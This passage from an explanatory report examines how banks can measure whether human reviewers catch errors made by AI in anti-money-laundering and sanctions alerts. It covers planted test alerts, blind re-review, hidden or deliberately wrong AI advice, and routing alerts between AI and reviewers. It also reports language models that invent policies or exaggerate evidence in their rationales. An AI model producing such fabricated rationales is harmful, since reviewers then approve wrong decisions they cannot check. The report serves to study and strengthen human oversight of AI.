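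KPMG goes further than the law when it assumes that review is mandatory and claims that regulators "simply won't accept AI as the final actor" on a case. AMLA's draft guidelines allowed automatic closing under conditions, and Starling's agent already decides alerts in Britain. KPMG also sells compliance services to banks that keep people in the process.

The arguments against mandatory review are stronger for alerts that software can check against firm facts, such as a name match with an obviously different date of birth. The AI makes few mistakes on these alerts, so each one a reviewer catches is very expensive. The arguments are weaker for transaction monitoring, where AI has missed a large share of suspicious alerts in tests and a bank rarely knows its own miss rate.

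The argument that reviewers could find more elsewhere also depends on the bank keeping them. The bank may well catch more laundering than before if it moves the 13,300 hours to neglected alerts. Cutting the eight jobs would instead lose up to 240 rescued alerts a year, with no extra detection to make up for them. The Dutch banks that expect to cut 2,600 jobs plan to take at least part of the benefit as lower costs.

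## How can a bank measure whether its reviewers catch errors?

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by giving them alerts whose correct answers it already knows, or by having someone else judge the same alerts from scratch. No bank or supervisor appears to have published such a test. Supervisors in several countries have tested name-screening software with sanctioned people's names, but their published results cover only what the software flags, not what reviewers then decide.

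### Why banks don't know the right answers

After a bank reports a customer, the authorities may investigate for years or do nothing, and they seldom tell the bank which. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, calls direct feedback from the authorities the best sign of whether reports are useful. But some national agencies give feedback only to the industry as a whole, which doesn't help a bank learn from a particular report.

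The group cites figures from Germany, where the authorities received 337,186 reports in 2022 and forwarded about 15% to law enforcement. Of the resulting cases for which there was feedback, 95% closed without prosecution. If that rate held for all forwarded reports, fewer than one report in 100 led to a prosecution. The other reports weren't necessarily mistakes, since a report requires only suspicion.

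Banks learn even less about customers they cleared. A bank might discover that it wrongly closed an alert if the police ask for the customer's records or a later alert exposes the customer, but otherwise it gets no feedback. In INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), Govind Nair argues that every alert, case and label in this field carries some uncertainty that can't be removed. The problem is less severe in name screening than in transaction monitoring.

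### Figures that seem to measure detection

Banks tend to track the figures they already have, such as the number of alerts and the share that lead to a report. The Wolfsberg Group criticises these for measuring "the quantity, as opposed to the usefulness, of the information provided". It says banks file defensive reports when they can't verify that a flagged payment was legitimate. A bank that does this files more reports per alert, but its reviewers may be no better at recognising laundering.

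The same ratio can lead a bank to switch off a useful rule. If reviewers don't recognise a scheme, they close the alerts about it, and the rule that raised them looks unproductive. The Wolfsberg Group recommends using productivity, along with the value of past reports, to decide which monitoring to stop. In a footnote, it adds that banks should keep testing whatever they stop. Without those tests, a bank might never find out that its reviewers were wrong to close the alerts.

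The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is no better as a measure, because it doesn't show which reviewer is best. In the invented queue of 100,000 alerts, a perfect reviewer would agree with 94.9% of the AI's recommendations, the deferential reviewer from the earlier comparison with 96.5%, and the independent one with 90%.

Quality assurance pass rates can mislead because a checker may only assess whether the reviewer followed the procedure and explained the decision, and a wrong closure can meet both tests. Even if checkers spotted every wrong closure, the pass rate would be only slightly lower for reviewers who miss many more reportable alerts. In the invented queue, 99.4% of closures would pass if reviewers escalated 80% of the reportable alerts, and 98.4% would pass if they escalated only 50%.

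### Models that learn from past decisions

A model trained on reviewers' decisions may repeat their mistakes. Suppose a bank labels each alert by whether it led to a report, and second-level investigators clear all the innocent alerts that reviewers escalated. Of the 3,000 reportable alerts, 2,400 then have the right label, and the 600 that reviewers wrongly closed are labeled "innocent".

If reviewers missed those 600 at random, the model may still learn the right pattern, because most similar alerts have the right label. But if reviewers nearly always closed alerts about one scheme, such as invoices for consulting work that nobody did, the model will learn to treat the scheme as innocent.

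Testing the model against the same labels hides the problem. A model that matched the labels exactly would get a perfect score while missing 600 of the 3,000 reportable alerts. A model that found all of them would appear to raise 600 false alarms, so the bank would choose the worse model. If the bank then let that model auto-close alerts, reviewers would never see the scheme again and couldn't correct the labels.

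*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* advises banks to re-rate old reports so that a model can learn from well-founded suspicions rather than defensive filings. That could remove some wrong escalations from the training data, but it leaves the closed alerts as they are. The first statement's suggestion to also train on law enforcement's requests for records is more promising here, because those requests don't depend on the bank's judgement. The Wolfsberg Group also recommends tracking recall, the share of suspicious cases that a model finds. But recall counts only known cases, so an undiscovered wrong closure doesn't lower it.

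### Planting alerts with known answers

A bank can plant test alerts among the real ones in its review queue and see whether reviewers escalate them. To make one, it takes a case that ended in a conviction, changes the names and dates, and builds an account history around the suspicious payments. After a reviewer decides, the bank records the decision and withdraws the alert so that nobody files a report on a fictitious customer. The share of these alerts that reviewers escalate is their detection rate for cases of that kind. The bank could also plant alerts based on innocent activity to measure how often reviewers escalate those by mistake.

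Airports run a test of this kind by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software altered the images of 2.9% of bags.

Buser and colleagues mainly asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If the images weren't too easy, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 214 images on average.

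At the airport's rate, a bank reviewer who handles 10,000 alerts a year would get 290 planted ones. Reviewing them would take about 48 hours at ten minutes each. A bank needs far fewer planted alerts to measure a whole team. If the team receives 100 in total and escalates 80, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did well on planted images were more likely to find the smuggled items, so the planted images measure a relevant skill. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. A bank could use planted alerts to compare reviewers, or one year with the next, but its true detection rate would probably be lower than its rate on planted alerts.

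Planted images may be easier to spot because some look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images. The ratings imply that 34% of planted images have visible flaws or show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected among loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected into a bag. A planted alert would also look fake if the account showed ten cash deposits but no rent, groceries or phone bill. Adding the suspicious payments to a disguised copy of a real customer's history should make the alert more convincing.

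Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. Planting cases also increases the share that reviewers should flag, which may itself improve detection while the test lasts. A bank can plant only schemes it has thought of.

### Having a fresh reviewer judge the same alerts

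Re-reviewing real alerts can reveal schemes that nobody thought to plant. The bank draws closed alerts at random and removes the first reviewer's decision and comments, along with any AI recommendation. It mixes in some escalated alerts so the second reviewer can't assume that every alert was closed. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior investigator settles the case without knowing who decided what.

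The senior investigator is necessary because most disagreements may be the second reviewer's mistakes, as in the earlier example. Removing the first decision matters because someone who has just read "closed, proceeds of house sale" may check that explanation instead of looking for another. The re-check of 30 cases at Monzo wasn't blind in this way, because the expert was also assessing how the reviewers had handled each case.

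A blind re-review still compares one opinion with another. If everyone at the bank has learned the same bad rule, the second reviewer and the senior investigator will both confirm the first reviewer's mistake. A reviewer from outside the bank is less likely to have learned that rule.

### How many checks are enough?

A re-review needs a large sample because wrong closures are a small share of all closures. If a share p of closures is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen closures are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. That value is the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong closures when the sample contains no errors. If a bank checks 3,000 randomly chosen closures and finds no error, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.1% of all closures are wrong.

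That assumes the checker never overlooks an error. If the checker detects only a share s of the wrong closures, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). The table applies this to the 92,750 closures in the invented queue:

| Checks with no error found | Upper limit if the checker detects every error | Upper limit if the checker detects half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or about 2,780 wrong closures | 6%, or about 5,570 |
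| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 280 | 0.6%, or about 560 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or about 93 | 0.2%, or about 186 |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or about 28 | 0.06%, or about 56 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 closed alerts therefore gives a bank almost no reassurance. In the hypothetical queue, where 0.65% of closures are wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about half the time, even though reviewers were missing a fifth of the reportable alerts.

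In 3,000 checks of that queue, a perfect checker would find about 19 wrong closures. Allowing for chance, this implies between roughly 350 and 920 wrong closures in the year. If the bank knows that 2,400 of its escalated alerts were reportable, its detection rate is between 72% and 87%. At ten minutes per alert, the 3,000 checks take 500 hours. A careful re-review would take longer, but still far less than the 13,300 hours of full review in the earlier cost example.

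The bank can learn more from the same hours of checking if it checks a larger share of the riskier closures, gives every closure a known chance of selection, and weights the results accordingly. If it checks only the files that look doubtful, it will find more errors but can't calculate an overall error rate.

A low overall error rate can also hide a scheme that reviewers consistently miss. Suppose the queue contains 93 alerts about one scheme and reviewers wrongly close them all. Those errors would add just 0.1 percentage points to the share of closures that are wrong, but a launderer who used that scheme would never be caught.

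### Hiding the AI's advice on random alerts

A bank can also hide the AI's advice on, say, one alert in ten to test whether the advice makes reviewers better or worse, which planting and re-review don't show. The software picks these alerts at random and records the AI's recommendation, but the reviewer sees only the evidence. Because of the random selection, alerts with and without advice should otherwise be alike, so a large difference in reviewers' decisions is probably due to the advice.

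The bank can measure how much the AI's advice influences reviewers, without knowing which decisions are right, by comparing reviewers who see the advice with reviewers who don't. In the invented queue, the AI recommends closing 92,450 alerts. Reviewers like the independent one would escalate 5.2% of them without seeing the advice, while deferential reviewers who see it would escalate 1.1%. A few hundred alerts in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

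To find out whether the influence is harmful, the bank would also have to re-review a sample from both groups blind. Over the whole queue, that gap amounts to 3,870 alerts that reviewers would escalate only without the advice. The advice leads them to wrongly close the 180 that are reportable, but it also stops them from wrongly escalating the 3,690 that are innocent.

Bono made a similar comparison in the phishing trial, and Grimon and Mills made one in real child-protection cases, so such a test is possible even in live work with serious consequences. When a reviewer who can't see the AI's advice reaches a different decision from the AI, the bank could limit the risk by sending the alert to a second reviewer.

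This test is harder to run when an AI agent also gathers the evidence. Even if the agent's recommendation is hidden, the evidence it selected can still influence the reviewer, so the reviewer would have to collect the evidence from scratch, which takes longer. Reviewers who know that some alerts will come without a recommendation may also check all the others more carefully, which would make the recommendations seem less influential than they normally are.

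### Giving reviewers wrong advice on purpose

A bank can measure the correction rate directly by showing reviewers wrong recommendations. It collects old alerts on which a panel of experienced investigators agrees. It loads copies into a training system, attaches mostly correct recommendations and a few wrong ones with plausible explanations, and counts how many of the wrong ones reviewers reverse. A second group should judge the same alerts without recommendations, so the bank can tell whether reviewers missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because the alerts were hard.

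The training system prevents a planted error from causing a real wrong closure or the loss of an innocent customer's account. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a related option called "mystery shopping", in which a firm deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the human reviewer's input is meaningful. The regulator doesn't report results from any firm that has tried it.

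Bono's trial is the best example of this kind of test. Its analysts corrected 54% of false "not malicious" verdicts. If a bank planted 100 wrong recommendations and its reviewers corrected the same share, the 95% confidence interval for their correction rate would run from about 44% to 64%.

The test's main weakness is that it has to make errors more common than they are at work. In the invented queue, only one in about 308 of the AI's recommended closures is wrong. To show a reviewer 20 errors at that rate, the bank would need more than 6,000 alerts and 1,000 hours. With one error in every ten alerts, 200 alerts would be enough, but reviewers would soon notice that the AI was unreliable and check it more carefully. They may also try harder because they know it is a test. Their correction rate in the test is therefore likely to be higher than it is at work.

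Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own. A bank that has already done a blind re-review can avoid this problem by reusing the AI errors it found there.

### What supervisors have tested

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, has published some of the most detailed results on name-screening software. For its *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024), it gave 19 banks a list of 5,000 names from the UN and EU sanctions lists to run through their systems. Some names appeared exactly as listed, and others had altered spellings.

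On average, the banks' customer-screening systems flagged 86.3% of the exact names and 63.9% of the altered ones. The best system caught 96.1% of the altered names and the worst 5.0%. Four of the weakest banks used the same system and objected that the format of the test data had disadvantaged that system.

Other supervisors have run similar tests:

- FIN-FSA (2026), the Finnish supervisor, tested 17 firms. With altered names, it rated the results as good at only seven firms in customer screening and five in payment screening.
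- The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) gives success rates of 90% for exact names and 75% for slightly altered ones in Britain. These are shares of the "alerts raised", so they may not be comparable with the Swedish figures.
- Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024) draws on tests of 45 systems at 22 institutions. Four of the systems were manual, so people presumably did some of the searching there.
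- The CBUAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) covers 30 firms in the United Arab Emirates, whose central bank warned that a firm swamped with false matches may miss true ones.

The vendor AML Analytics says regulators use its transaction-monitoring tests to see whether firms' systems detect known warning signs, so these too are tests of software.

A bank can fail to recognise a customer even when its software performs well in a test. If software flags 63.9% of altered names and reviewers escalate 80% of those matches, the bank catches about 51% of the altered names. At Bank of Scotland, a test with altered names might have exposed the spelling problem that OFSI found in the software, but not the staff's later mistake about the customer's sanctions status.

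The FCA has evidence that people make such errors but no rate for them. It lists poor alert handling among the most common causes of the suspected sanctions breaches that firms report. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation and missed the link to a sanctioned ship owner. The FCA also found that 95% of firms that regularly screen their customers had identified no true match among them since 2022. Those firms can't calculate a detection rate from their own records, so planted matches may be their only way to test reviewers.

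*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover human oversight. For name screening, though, supervisors already have lists of altered names with known answers, and they could have banks' reviewers decide the alerts that those names produce. In Sweden, each altered name that the software caught produced about seven alerts on average, and nearly 50 in one system, so the test would also show whether reviewers still recognise a sanctioned person after closing dozens of false matches.

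## Which ways of combining people and AI catch more errors?

When researchers tested whether explanations from the AI help professional fraud analysts catch its mistakes, the explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first judgement should catch more errors, but also produces more wrong escalations and can nearly double the work. Most of the evidence comes from fraud detection, medicine and online experiments, so it can suggest what a bank should try on money-laundering alerts but can't prove what will work.

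### Explaining a score

Two experiments at the same online retailer tested explanations of fraud-risk scores on the same three professional fraud analysts. The retailer's software scored each purchase, and the analysts decided on those with middling scores. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used purchases of which half were fraudulent in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) objected that the real share was about 15% and repeated the experiment at that rate, with larger samples, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

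| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, 50% fraud** | | | |
| Purchase data only | 62% | 36% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57% to 60% | 26% to 31% | 43 to 50 |
| **Second experiment, 15% fraud** | | | |
| Purchase data only | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 81% to 83% | 38% to 41% | 58 to 67 |
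| Data, score and random explanation | 83% | 39% | 56 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though that improvement could be due to chance. In the second, the score saved nearly half a minute per purchase, and analysts caught as much fraud as before. Explanations used up some of the time saved and brought no measurable benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured benefit mainly by how much money wrong decisions would lose the retailer, rather than by accuracy. An analyst who approved everything would have been about 85% accurate.

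The random explanations listed facts unrelated to how the model reached its score. Analysts felt less confident with these, but they decided about as well as they did with real explanations. The real explanations mostly changed how confident analysts felt. They said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with only the score.

The experiment had only three analysts and about 75 fraudulent purchases per version, so the fall in fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, could be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The analysts saw the versions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the task is similar to reviewing scored alerts in a bank, and the results give little reason to expect that a list of risk factors will help reviewers catch errors.

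### Rationales written by a language model

A written rationale is easier to read than a list of risk factors, and anti-money-laundering staff seem to like it. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC in which a language model turns the ten strongest factors behind a score into a short explanation. Three analysts used the system for a month to look for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminals' money. They said the rationales helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor.

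Analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, up from 61% under the old system. But the new system also replaced the old rules with a scoring model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. The analysts also decided which alerts counted as confirmed, so a rationale that persuaded them to confirm an alert about an innocent customer would have raised the figure. Evaluators checked rationales for 20 confirmed mules and rated the chosen language model 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The models they compared sometimes exaggerated a factor's influence, occasionally tenfold. Because all 20 customers were mules, the check doesn't show what the language model writes when the scoring model flags an innocent customer.

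Other tests with anti-money-laundering staff have also relied on opinions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports and put their completeness at 70% and the time saved at 61%. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals preferred explanations that traced a path of payments to ones that listed features. Neither test measured how many of the AI's errors the staff caught.

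*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure errors, but with members of the public. The researchers asked 320 people online to predict whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation. People who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra agreement seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong.

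Seeing the AI's reasoning helped people a great deal in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where they answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they were right 48.5% of the time and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. When they also saw its reasoning, they were right 72.5% of the time and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes. These figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60% of the time, so people did much worse than the AI without its reasoning and much better with it.

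The type of task probably explains the difference. A logic question contains everything a person needs to check the argument. A name-screening alert often does too, since the reviewer can compare the rationale with both records. But a rationale for closing a transaction monitoring alert may rest on something the reviewer can't confirm from the file, such as what the customer really sells.

An AI's explanations can also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people online decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, they could open two documents on the same screen. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation.

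People given explanations didn't follow wrong verdicts significantly more often, perhaps because most still read some of the evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to outside sources, and only 10% to 28% did. A bank that uses written rationales should therefore put the account records beside them rather than in another system.

### Making the AI cite its evidence

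Torres and colleagues' triage system checks the language model's rationale for its recommendation before anyone reads it. The system first collects the bank's policies, the customer's details, the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. The model may cite only these items, and it must list evidence against its recommendation and any missing information. If the model cites an item that doesn't exist, or gives an amount or date that conflicts with the records, a checking program rejects the error and the model tries again.

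The last step tests whether the evidence the model cites affects its recommendation. As well as changing facts in the alert, the system removes important evidence and runs the model again. If the model gives the same recommendation for the same reason, the removed evidence didn't affect it. Explanations responded properly to the removal of evidence 76% of the time with this test built in, compared with 57% when the system retrieved evidence but didn't run the test. The rate of wrong amounts and dates also fell from 6% to 3%, and that of invented policies from 5% to 2%.

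For 58% of alerts, the system could also identify a small change that would reverse its recommendation. This might be more useful to a reviewer than the rationale. Suppose the model recommends escalating the alert about the ten cash deposits, but would recommend closing it if the customer ran an ice-cream stall. The reviewer then knows to check whether the customer runs one.

No human reviewers took part in the evaluation, though, and Torres and colleagues left expert review to future work. They showed that the checks make explanations more reliable, but didn't test whether reviewers would catch more wrong recommendations. More reliable explanations wouldn't necessarily help, since the fraud analysts did no better with real explanations than with random ones.

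### Judging before the advice appears

A bank could make reviewers record their own decision before it shows them the AI's, so that they can't defer to the AI when they first decide. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which measures that made people deliberate reduced their reliance on bad advice, though people liked these measures less. It describes the experiments as research on AI advice in general, not on bank alerts.

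In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts estimated tumour cells before they saw the AI's answer, and they rarely switched to it. This fits the idea that people stick to a judgement they have already made, but these experts might have resisted the advice even if they had seen it first.

The number of errors caught also depends on how the bank settles disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. If reviewers can change their decision after seeing the AI's advice, some will defer to it. The bank could instead escalate every alert that either the reviewer or the AI flags. In the invented queue, an independent reviewer and the AI would then find 2,940 reportable alerts, compared with 2,700 for the AI alone. They would also wrongly escalate about 4,610 more alerts, or 19 for each extra reportable alert.

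Reviewers also have to investigate each alert themselves, so the bank loses most of the time savings an AI agent would bring. The bank could ask for a first judgement only on alerts that the AI recommends closing, but reviewers would soon realise that the AI had recommended closing every alert they received. Mixing in some alerts that the AI recommends escalating would help to hide this.

### A second reader

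If two reviewers each miss 20% of reportable alerts independently, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the bank escalates every alert that either reviewer wants to escalate, they would find 2,880 reportable alerts in the invented queue instead of 2,400, but wrong escalations would nearly double, from 4,850 to about 9,460. If both reviewers had to agree, wrong escalations would fall to about 240, but they would find only 1,920 reportable alerts.

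A bank follows the stricter rule whenever people can only overturn the AI's escalations. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a simulated example with computer-security alerts. When the simulated analysts could check only 12% of alerts, the false alarm rate was 12.6% and the detection rate was 97.1%. With enough analysts to check every alert, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but the detection rate also fell, to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed about one real attack in ten.

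The figure of 4% also assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if they work from the same file. Suppose that for 15% of reportable alerts, the file lacks the fact that would reveal the laundering, so both reviewers close them. If each reviewer also misses about 6% of the remaining alerts, each misses 20% in total, but both miss just over 15%. Of every 100 reportable alerts, the second reviewer then catches fewer than five that the first missed, instead of 16. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss a share m² + ρm(1 − m). The correlation in this example is about 0.7.

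Shared advice has a similar effect. The deferential reviewer from the earlier comparison misses 375 of the 3,000 reportable alerts, or 12.5%. If two such reviewers made independent errors, they would both miss only 1.6%. But the AI wrongly recommends closing 300 of the alerts, and these account for 240 of the 375 misses. The second reader sees the same bad advice, so both reviewers miss about 6.6%. A second reader should therefore work blind, as in the re-reviews described earlier, and preferably gather the evidence separately.

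Laboratory experiments in which a second person searched for rare targets had mixed results. Singapore's regulator has recommended that two people verify money-laundering alerts, but the accounts of its inspections don't compare detection rates with and without a second reader. A second reader can also help only if they receive the alert, which didn't happen at American Express. Re-reading all 92,750 closed alerts in the invented queue would take about 15,500 hours at ten minutes each.

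### Sending each alert to whoever is likeliest to be right

A bank could avoid much of that work by having either the AI or one reviewer decide each alert. In a method called learning to defer, software estimates how likely the AI and each reviewer are to judge an alert correctly, then assigns it to the one most likely to be right. For example, one reviewer may be good at judging cash businesses but poor with trade invoices.

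If the AI gives a probability p that an alert is reportable, its own decision will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The software compares this with each reviewer's estimated chance of being right, which it learns from their past decisions. The AI decides the alert if its own chance of being right is the highest.

The best reviewer might then receive far too many alerts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, deal with this by assigning a whole batch at once, with a limit for each reviewer. Suppose two reviewers can each take one alert, and the software estimates these chances of a correct decision:

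| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Alert 2 | 85% | 50% |

Reviewer A is the better choice for alert 1, but giving it to A leaves alert 2 to reviewer B, and the expected total is 1.4 correct decisions. Giving alert 1 to B and alert 2 to A raises the expected total to 1.65. The method can also give more weight to missed cases than to false alarms.

Alves and colleagues, who mostly worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on synthetic applications for bank accounts. In five of six scenarios, it reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by 9% to 19% compared with random assignment. In the sixth, it made no clear difference. The nine analysts were also simulated, and a formula generated their mistakes from the details of each application, which may make them easier to predict than real people's. Even so, when a missed fraud counted about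 88 times as much as a false alarm, the software couldn't predict the analysts' mistakes better than chance.

Researchers have tested learning to defer with real people's answers, but those answers were about pictures. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), one version reached about 96% accuracy with 20 online workers, while a competing method sent every picture to people. A person's reliability can also change during a session, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. In its picture data, though, only 18 of 2,571 workers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session.

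A bank would have a more basic problem, because the software needs to know when reviewers were right. If the bank used the reviewers' own decisions as the correct answers, every reviewer would look perfect, so it would first need planted alerts with known answers or blind re-reviews. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, uses assumed values for how long analysts take over a case and how often they recognise each type of fraud, because of a similar lack of data.

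Routing can also make good reviewers look bad, because they may receive the hardest alerts. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving every reviewer some random cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for the software.

A simpler rule is to involve a person when two automated systems disagree. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examines this rule for a fraud model and an AI agent, and notes that little evidence exists so far. The rule can't catch errors that both systems make. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a more cautious default of leaving cases with analysts unless recent random audits support automating them.

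### Having the AI check the people

A bank can also reverse the usual order, so that people decide first and an AI rereads the alerts they closed. In the invented queue, reviewers close 92,750 alerts, 600 of them wrongly. Suppose the AI flags 90% of the wrong closures and 5% of the correct ones. It would send back about 5,150 alerts, including 540 of the wrong closures. Reviewing these again would take about 860 hours, and a reviewer with an 80% detection rate would catch 432 of the errors, or one for about every two hours of work. When people spent ten minutes on each of the AI's closures, catching one error took at least 56 hours.

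The 90% is probably too high, because alerts that people missed are likely to be harder than average. But even if the AI flagged only a quarter of the wrong closures, each one caught would take less than seven hours. This is therefore one of the least time-consuming ways to catch more errors, provided the bank already pays people to review every alert. A bank that wants AI to reduce that first review would save nothing on it.

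The AI also has to detect errors that the reviewers missed. An AI that had advised the reviewers would probably approve the closures it had recommended. A model trained on their past decisions could miss the same errors they did. An AI that compared each reviewer's note with the file might do better. At TD Bank, it could have flagged that the reviewer cited a date-of-birth mismatch when the dates were the same.

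This is arithmetic, not a trial result. Huyut's models and Torres and colleagues' system decided alerts from scratch, so their error rates may not apply to alerts that a person has already closed.

### Authority, time and practice

Reviewers who notice an error must also be able to act on it. The child-protection staff needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the highest scores, and extra work discouraged corrections in the greenhouse-gas experiment. A bank could at least make disagreeing with the AI as quick as agreeing. Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that people rely less on bad advice when they have more to gain from checking it, which is another reason not to reward reviewers for closing alerts.

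Limiting reviewers' workload gives them more time for each alert but leaves some alerts unread. At OCBC, the model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold to suit this capacity, and about one in five known money mules in their test scored below it. Such a limit may be the best use of three analysts, but a bank that sets one should keep sampling cases below the threshold, which U.S. Bank stopped doing.

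Laboratory experiments on rare targets suggest that practice with immediate feedback is better training than warnings. A bank would have to test its own training with planted alerts.

Reviewers' daily practice changes when AI takes the easy cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes risk staff moving from reviewing every item to investigating exceptions, among other tasks. This could make them better at finding true cases, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. If the AI in the cost example closed its 80,000 alerts without human review, 2,700 of the 20,000 left for reviewers would be reportable, which raises the share of reportable alerts they see from 3% to 13.5%. The retailer's fraud analysts already worked this way. Software approved about 82% of purchases automatically, and about 15% of those that reached the analysts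 were fraudulent.

The drawback is that reviewers would see fewer ordinary customers, and new reviewers might never learn what ordinary activity looks like. Warren and colleagues mention a concern that language models could erode professional skill, but their experiment didn't test it.

A bank could give reviewers some experience of ordinary customers by having them investigate a random 5% (4,000) of the 80,000 easy alerts without advice. That would take about 670 hours a year. Only about 15 of the 4,000 alerts would be reportable, too few to tell whether reviewers were losing their skill, so the bank would have to plant more reportable ones.
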